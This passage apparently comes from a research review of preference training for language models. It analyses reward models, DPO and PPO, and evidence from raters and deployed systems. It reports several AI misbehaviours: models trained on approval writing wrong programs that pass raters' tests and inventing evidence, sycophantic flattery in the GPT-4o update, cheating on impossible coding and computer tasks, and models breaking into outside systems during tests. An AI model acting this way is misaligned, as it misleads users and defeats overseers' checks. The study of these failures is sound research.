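| DPO, best preferred to high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| DPO, best preferred to worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Imitating the best answers, no comparisons | 35.8 | 79.5 | 74.1 |

Improving the preferred answer from low to best quality raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points. Changing the rejected answer had much less effect. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues improved the preferred answers while keeping the difference in quality within each pair about the same, and the score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they instead kept the preferred answers identical and widened the difference, the score rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

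The last row of the table shows that imitating the best answers accounts for 23.1 of the 23.8 points that DPO gained on AlpacaEval. A researcher who reported only the DPO result might have credited the judgements with an improvement that came mostly from the answers. The judgements did help with instruction following, which DPO raised by 3.1 points and imitation did not improve.

There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If they are independent, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

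$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the rejected answers come from the reference model, which names Ramaphosa 40% of the time, and 75% of the preferred answers name Ramaphosa. With $\beta = 1$, the reference model cancels out of the formula and the trained model names Ramaphosa 75% of the time, matching the preferred answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, it names him 93% of the time. At a small $\beta$, DPO exaggerates the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so the trained model can surpass the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues describe the quality of the preferred answers as a ceiling on performance, but the formula implies a strict ceiling only in special cases.

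The finding also conflicts with an experiment by Ivison and colleagues. They divided UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers and trained on 10,000 pairs from each group. Models trained on answers from the strongest group, which included GPT-4, averaged 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest. They concluded that GPT-4's judgements mattered more than the quality of the answers. This is possible because comparing two weak answers can still teach a model which features are better. Ivison and colleagues started from a different model, used about a quarter as many pairs and measured a wider range of abilities, so it is unclear why the two studies disagree.

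Studies of preference data could separate the effect of the preferred answers from the effect of the comparisons by including a model that only imitates the preferred answers. If DPO beats that model, the comparisons contribute something. Reversing or replacing labels while keeping the answers fixed would test the judgements more directly. Switching from GPT-4's overall scores to an average of separate scores is close to such a test, and it gained 0.7 points. Adding maths pairs to a mixture doesn't isolate the judgements, because it changes the prompts, answers and judgements at once.

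### Choosing which comparisons to use

Developers can also discard comparisons that are unlikely to help. One common rule keeps pairs with a large difference in reward-model scores, and another keeps pairs that the language model doesn't yet distinguish. The two rules often select different pairs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combined the rules by subtracting the size of the model's current log-ratio difference from the size of the reward difference. The result is high for pairs that satisfy both rules.

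Taking absolute values before subtracting protects against some wrong labels. In one example, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's log-ratios favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Ordinary subtraction gives $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$, about seven times the dataset average, so the rule would select this mislabelled pair as especially valuable. Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. The method outperformed both older rules with DPO and with SimPO, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one loss function. But it can only remove comparisons, and it would also remove a correctly labelled pair if the language model's log-ratios strongly favoured the wrong answer.

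Exactly which examples are selected may not matter much. When *Less Data, Better Alignment* changed its evaluators or their instructions, the selected examples overlapped with the original selection by only 71–85%. Yet scores on MT-Bench, which a language model grades out of 10, stayed between 7.45 and 7.48, and instruction following stayed between 56.6% and 57.0%. A third score stayed near 95%, where little improvement was possible. Either many different selections are equally good, or these benchmarks can't detect how they differ.

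### A more accurate reward model and a worse policy

In PPO, the data affect the language model only through the reward model, so a more accurate reward model should lead to a better policy. Ivison and colleagues tested this by enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters and by training it on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 comparisons instead of UltraFeedback alone. They measured accuracy with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

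| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 answers | Policy's average after PPO | Policy's GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The best-of-16 scores cover fewer benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with the PPO averages. The mixture raised the 13B reward model's accuracy by 18.8 points, but the policy's average fell by 0.6. A fall that small could be chance, but the policy clearly did not improve in proportion to the reward model's accuracy. The 70B model trained on UltraFeedback produced the best policy, mainly because of a 5-point gain in maths.

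Part of the explanation may be what RewardBench measures. The 13B reward model's largest gain from the mixture was on safety, where accuracy rose from 52% to 86%. The language model already scored about 92 on safety before PPO, so better safety judgements from the reward model could not have raised the language model's average much.

### Accuracy on the wrong answers

RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, but during PPO the reward model has to score whatever the language model currently writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) demonstrates the problem in a small artificial example where a policy chooses points on a plane. The reward model was accurate for the points the policy chose at first. As the policy moved, accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with more weight on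 points near the current policy restored its accuracy there. Three rounds of this brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stagnated.

Best-of-N avoids most of this problem because its answers always come from the original model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four, and tested 113 reward models on it. The scores correlated at 0.87 with performance when each reward model chose the best of 16 answers.

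The relationship was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with 17 different reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 before preference training and 60.3 after DPO. When the reward model had the same origin as the language model and had trained on similar prompts, PPO roughly matched DPO for all reward model benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5. A very poor reward model led to a worse policy, but above a moderate level, a more accurate reward model hardly helped.

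### Mismatch between the reward model and the policy

Some reward models with high scores on the benchmark produced much worse policies. Malik and colleagues found that this happened when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, even if both were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It also happened, to a lesser degree, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the problem. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

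Unfamiliar prompts also caused problems in the 2024 study. With the 70B reward models, Ivison and colleagues raised the GSM8K score from 46% to as much as 62% by running PPO on the benchmark's own training prompts, without any new preference labels. But the 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on maths prompts than on the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve the overall average, and on a Llama 3 model it lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the model's score of 61.3 before preference training.

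### Too little variation to learn from

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor guide for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers that the language model is likely to write. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, change an answer's probability according to how far its reward is above or below the current average. In the simplest case, the push on each answer is

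$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the model's answers.

Suppose three answers are equally likely. An accurate reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A less accurate one scores them 1, 0 and 0.2, which puts the last two in the wrong order. The push towards the best answer is 0.003 with the accurate model and 0.2 with the other, which is 60 times as strong. A developer could multiply all the scores by a constant, but that doesn't help if the scores vary a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

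The variation in scores also depends on the language model. If a model nearly always writes the same kind of answer, its answers will receive similar scores, even from a reward model that clearly separates another model's answers. The best reward model for one starting policy may therefore not be the best for another, and no benchmark that tests reward models alone can identify the best one for a given policy.

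### When a wrong reward helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, went further and proved that an incorrect reward can sometimes lead to faster improvement than the true one. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and the model gives it 1% of the time. It gives a mediocre answer, with a reward of 0.8, 20% of the time, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the formula gives a push of 0.016 towards the best answer and 0.284 towards the mediocre one. The model soon gives the mediocre answer most of the time and takes a long time to move away from it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer has a positive push, and the model moves towards it directly.

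Some scoring errors make no practical difference, such as a wrong score for an answer that the model almost never gives. High scores for bad answers are harmful. So are middling scores for bad answers that the model already gives often, because those middling scores can hold back training even without reward hacking. This analysis assumes a simplified model with exact gradients and a single prompt.

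Shang and colleagues devised an adjusted measure of accuracy that ignores a ranking error if the reward model scores all the worse answers below the language model's current average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the gold standard. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But for every measure they tried, the correlation with improvement was below 0.4, and it was sometimes negative.

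This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that larger and better-trained proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. But their reward models all came from one family and learned from the same gold model, so they differed in few other ways, while the 13 reward models here varied much more widely. Accuracy may be a useful guide when a developer improves one reward model step by step, but a poor one for choosing among reward models from different sources.

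If a reward model becomes much more accurate but the policy changes little, that doesn't show that the objective is unimportant. The accuracy gain may have been on irrelevant answers, or the optimizer may have been unable to use the new scores.

### Curating labels on a large scale

In the largest recent effort to improve reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) changed the data but kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained on 26 million of them.

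They began with a smaller set of about one million pairs. Human annotators labelled some of these under strict rules. They were required to check facts with a search engine, and for code they used a language model to run the program. Other language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, found the human-labelled pairs that it got wrong, and searched the collection for more pairs like them. After eight rounds, they processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically, using reward models to decide which labels to keep and which needed checking.

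The resulting reward models did much better than earlier ones on an average of seven benchmarks:

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Skywork model, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 | 70B | 95.1 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6B | 85.2 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 | 3B | 93.0 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8B | 93.7 | 79.3 |

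The 3B Llama model beat its 8B predecessor by 8 points, so a larger network can't explain the gain. The gain doesn't show up on RewardBench, where the two models' scores are almost identical. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found more generally that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on other benchmarks. They also compared several reward models that modified the loss or architecture of their earlier 27B model. None had a higher average than the original, although the comparison covers only one series of models.

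Requiring annotators to check facts can narrow the specification gap, while extending their judgements to millions of pairs mainly narrows the estimation gap. Any mistake in the rules or guiding examples spreads to all those pairs. The paper's ablations suggest that careful curation and scale both contributed. The paper also reports good results in downstream training, but the PPO results in *RewardBench 2* are a reason not to expect an 8-point gain in reward-model accuracy to produce a similar gain in the policy.

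### When the grader shares the labeller's preferences

GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval, so a model can score well on AlpacaEval by learning GPT-4's biases. Ivison and colleagues saw signs of this when they weakened the KL penalty. The AlpacaEval 2 score was highest at the weakest penalty they showed, while the GSM8K score fell. They also ran PPO for three passes through the prompts instead of one. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but the score on a test of following precise instructions peaked halfway through the first pass, and the GSM8K score peaked at its end. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that these PPO models were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high length-controlled AlpacaEval scores.

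The same overlap could inflate the advantage of synthetic data over human data. UltraFeedback's largest gains were in truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-based classifiers grade the whole truthfulness category, and GPT-4 grades two of the three instruction-following benchmarks. HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements, has no such advantage. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to define which answers were best. Improving the preferred answers from low to best gained 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on GSM8K, where the correct answer is known. This difference is not proof of a shared bias, because maths may depend less on preference data.

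Filtering can strengthen the effect. Removing every pair on which the reward model disagrees with the original label also removes the cases in which the human rater was right and the reward model was wrong. A benchmark whose judge has similar preferences would then record the loss as an improvement. Detecting this loss would require judgements from people who did not label the data.

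## Evidence from human raters and deployed models

The gold-model experiments leave out human raters' mistakes. A model trained on raters' choices may learn to write answers that they misjudge more often. Researchers can test this on tasks where the correct answer is known to the researchers but hard for raters to check in the time they have.

### Raters who accept more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-option question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Careful readers without a time limit had established the right answers to the story questions, and each coding problem came with about 34 tests.

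The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters tested programs. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 for a program that passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

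People judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading-comprehension question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

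| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first column, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

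The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests people tried. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

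As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained with the correct answer as the reward. Correctness rose, and the acceptance of wrong answers grew much less. This suggests that the reward, not PPO, caused the problem.

### Why a better optimizer would make this worse

A correct program and a wrong one that both pass the simple tests get the same reward, so training can't favour the correct one. Suppose a problem is so hard that only 2% of the model's programs are correct, while 18% are wrong but pass the simple tests. With $\beta = 0.25$:

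| | Correct | Wrong, passes simple tests | Fails simple tests | Share of wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 18% | 80% | 18% |
| Algorithm stops partway | 6% | 54% | 40% | 57% |
| Exact maximizer | 9% | 84% | 7% | 92% |

Correct programs become more common, but there are still nine deceptive programs for every correct one. Whether this is progress depends on how much harm comes from trusting a wrong program. If a correct program is worth 1, an obviously broken one 0 and a wrong one that the user trusts −1, the average value falls from −0.16 to −0.48 and then to −0.75. The optimization gap at the middle stage is negative, and a more faithful algorithm would remove the protection the rougher one gave. More labels from the same hurried raters wouldn't help either.

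### A dispute over the reading experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on the study, noticed that the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, and went through the code. They published what they found in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

During training, the code cut the stories to under 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other information.

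They then reran the version with the Arena reward, but gave both networks the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original setup had produced no gain. When they truncated the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. So access to the full story accounts for most of the gain, and the newer model or the added reasoning was enough to stop the decline.

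This makes the reading task much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training. A reward that can't depend on the story has an enormous specification gap, but a developer can close it quickly once somebody notices it. The human study still shows that people given three minutes for a story of several thousand words are easy to persuade, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part.

The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions but left the rest intact. It also limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The result depends on ten raters, and the increase in their errors was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive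 affects models trained in the standard way.

### Agreement in the preference data

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a second example of the same problem, with far more data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found sycophancy in all of them. When asked "Are you sure?" after an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

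To see whether the training data encouraged this, they took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 mark how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

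Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

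One test comes close to isolating the effect of the reward. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the Claude 2 reward model picked the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, its pick was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With the same model and the same best-of-N selection, an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer reduced this to about 25%. In those remaining cases, no better judge would have helped, because the model had produced no truthful answer to choose.

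Optimization had mixed effects overall. Best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model made answers to ordinary prompts less likely to repeat a user's mistakes, while the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 made them more likely to do so. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the optimizer may not explain the difference.

*Agreement* is a blunt measure, though, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. It used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The margin below is how often the preferred answer endorsed the claim more than the other answer did, minus how often it endorsed the claim less.

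| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreement mostly where the user had a point. In Chatbot Arena, raters favoured it even more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Raters for Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people in five countries to capture differences in values, slightly preferred to be contradicted in such cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the bias toward agreement depends on who is asked and how, which is encouraging for efforts to collect better data. However, they audited only the labels and did not train models on them.

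### How training enlarges a small bias

A margin of a few points sounds harmless. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what optimization does with it. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over correcting ones. Exact optimization then changes the probability of agreement by

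$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose the agreeing answer wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, roughly the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. The fitted reward is then 0.24 higher for agreeing answers. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the exact solution agrees 24% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 74% at $\beta = 0.1$. An algorithm that stops short of the exact solution at $\beta = 0.1$ produces a model that agrees less than 74% of the time, so here too a better optimizer does more harm by making agreement more frequent.

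The factor $p(1-p)$ limits the reward's effect when the reference model rarely agrees with false claims. If it agrees once in a thousand answers, the same reward at $\beta = 0.1$ raises this only to about 1%. The reward also depends on how strong preferences are, as well as how often they favour agreement. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11, and the reward slightly favours correction even though most comparisons favour agreement.

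To find out how often real reward models favor agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken guess to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A stronger optimizer therefore helps most mistaken users but harms a large minority, depending on which type of answer the reward model scores higher.

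The paper proposes penalizing answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong. In the example above, a penalty of 0.24 would bring agreement back to exactly 20%. But training then needs a reliable detector for both agreement and error, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper proves that this penalty is the smallest correction that works but doesn't test it.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when raters judge answers to their own prompts, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. The high margin in Chatbot Arena, where visitors write the prompts, fits this conjecture, though the datasets differ in many other ways. The obvious remedy is to use separate raters, but as Ouyang and colleagues pointed out for InstructGPT, such raters have to guess what the user wanted.

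Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on each set of instructions, and again on instructions that favoured the opposite quality. The gap in unwarranted agreement between the two grew as training went on:

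| Training steps | Difference in unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the end, the gap was positive for all 20 qualities, but it was small given that the researchers had picked those qualities to produce it. For 20 randomly chosen qualities, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

Some sycophancy does not come from training. When the same researchers placed a short profile of the user before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by 7.0 points on average across 14 finished models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers who see a sycophantic answer from a deployed model therefore can't assume that the preference objective produced it.

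### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

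Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a new reward signal based on those ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

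A hypothetical example shows how changing the reward weights can sharply increase flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and users' ratings score it 2 points above. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward and 20% on ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, exact optimization produces flattery 2% of the time under the first weights and 88% under the second. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that such jumps can occur whenever two actions have nearly equal reward, and cites the GPT-4o episode as a possible case. Adding a term that rewards variety makes the change gradual but sacrifices some reward. In the example, with $\beta$ raised to 1, flattery rises only from 40% to 55%.

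OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users tried it and liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

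The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers. The testers' impressions were cruder evidence, but the testers were judging the model against written principles of conduct.

Afterwards OpenAI said that behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability could block a release even when its metrics are good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. In its first account it had also promised to favour long-term satisfaction over immediate reactions and to refine its training methods. Nearly all of these commitments concern what the company rewards and measures, and neither account mentions a fault in the optimization algorithm.

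OpenAI's accounts establish what it changed, what it tested, what its testers reported and that the released model behaved badly, but not that the thumbs-up signal was the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part" in combination. It had evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but no evidence that it did so broadly. Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so the recovery doesn't show which one was responsible. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, OpenAI would have had to train the update again without it, and neither account describes such a run.

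### Reward hacking in production models

Developers now train models on long tasks, such as programming or operating a computer, in which automatic checks supply much of the reward. Raters' biases matter less here, but a model can still learn to pass the check without doing the work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models that learn harmless-looking shortcuts in training may go on to deceive or conceal their intentions in other settings, and that some of this behaviour survives later safety training. If so, a badly specified reward can do harm beyond the task it was meant for, and the specification gap measured on that task underestimates the total harm.

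To measure the habit directly, testers give a model tasks that have no honest solution, so that any apparent success is an exploit. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives these rates:

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
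| Operating a computer | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer, with the instruction | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less on every test, and the plain instruction made a large difference to how often it cheated. For Opus 4.6, the instruction seems to have increased cheating on computer tasks. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, where most tasks can be done honestly.

Evidence from later in the year doesn't show a steady decline. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties", and the card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic also found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to. These findings can't be added to the April figures, because they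 cover different behaviour and give no comparable rate.

The clearest later numbers come from an investigation of real incidents. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. The models were pursuing their assigned tasks, and most of them explained away signs that the systems were real. In a simulated version of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Part of that drop is a return to normal, because Mythos 5 was an outlier.

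Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause. The reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests the rewards weren't directly encouraging it. Adding training tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning. The company is repairing or removing tasks whose rewards encourage bad behaviour, and it says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

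### What incidents can show

The GPT-4o episode shows that a faulty objective can get past a well-funded developer's tests and reach hundreds of millions of people, which no proof or synthetic experiment could establish. It is much weaker evidence of how large the specification gap usually is, or how it compares with the other two gaps.

Incident counts include only the failures that somebody notices. Flattery is conspicuous, and users reported it within days. A faulty program that passes every test its user thinks of produces no incident, or at least none that anybody traces to the training reward. The count also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins, and a fourth was later found in transcripts that search had missed.

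When an optimizer fails badly, the model tends to repeat itself or write nonsense, as the worst models of Spangher and colleagues did, and its developers discard it before release. A model that has successfully maximized a mistaken objective gets high scores and seems ready for release. Because of this selection, mistaken objectives will dominate any list of public incidents even if developers spend most of their time on optimizer failures.

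Incidents in deployed models have no control group. OpenAI changed several things at once, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause even with full access to its own models and training data. Attributing a failure to the reward requires an experiment that changes only the reward.

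## Experiments that change what is optimized

If the objective is the main obstacle, replacing it while keeping the starting model and algorithm fixed should produce a clearly better model, and the improvement should last as training continues. Researchers have tried a new way of counting raters' votes, written principles, a separate list of criteria for each prompt, and programs that check the answer.

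### Another way to count votes

A comparison records which answer a user chose but not how strongly they preferred it, so training with the standard loss can give a higher reward to the answer with the lower average utility, as in the distortion proofs. Suppose 70% of users value answer A 1 point more than answer B, and the other 30% value A 4 points less than B. A's average utility is then 0.5 points lower than B's. But the larger group chooses A 73% of the time and the smaller group chooses it 2% of the time, so A wins 52% of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

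*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyzes the standard loss when one reward function has to fit many such comparisons. If utilities are linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers are normally distributed, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the user picks the first answer in a pair, so the users with the strongest preferences have the least influence. Someone who typically picks one answer 60% of the time has a weight of 0.24, compared with 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time.

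The sign estimator changes the loss to

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big)\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the rater chose $x_1$ and 0 otherwise. This loss counts how many comparisons the reward ranks in the wrong order and ignores the margin, so on any pair the best it can do is side with the majority.

The majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility if people's deviations from the average preference are symmetric, meaning that deviations in opposite directions are equally common. With symmetric deviations, the vote splits evenly only when two answers have the same average utility. In the example with A and B, the deviations aren't symmetric, so the sign estimator would also choose A. The estimator avoids the impossibility result of Gölz and colleagues only by also assuming that deviations are symmetric.

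The method also has practical drawbacks. A step function has no useful slope for training, so Aouad and colleagues replaced it with an S-shaped curve that steepens during training. Their error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

They tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers treated utilities fitted to these estimates as the person's true utilities. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the learned reward and the true average utility was 63° for the standard loss and 41° for the sign estimator. The share of pairs that the reward ranked differently from the true average fell from about 13% with the standard loss to 8% with the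 sign estimator. A method that sorted raters into two groups also improved on the standard loss, but less than the sign estimator did, even though it used information about which comparisons came from the same person.

The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some departure from it. But the improvement is in the reward, not in a language model trained on it, and an AI model supplied all the preferences.

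Like Nash learning, the sign estimator changes the objective, although it looks like a new algorithm. A developer can implement it by changing the loss, as with a variant of DPO, but it narrows a specification gap.

### Judging by written principles

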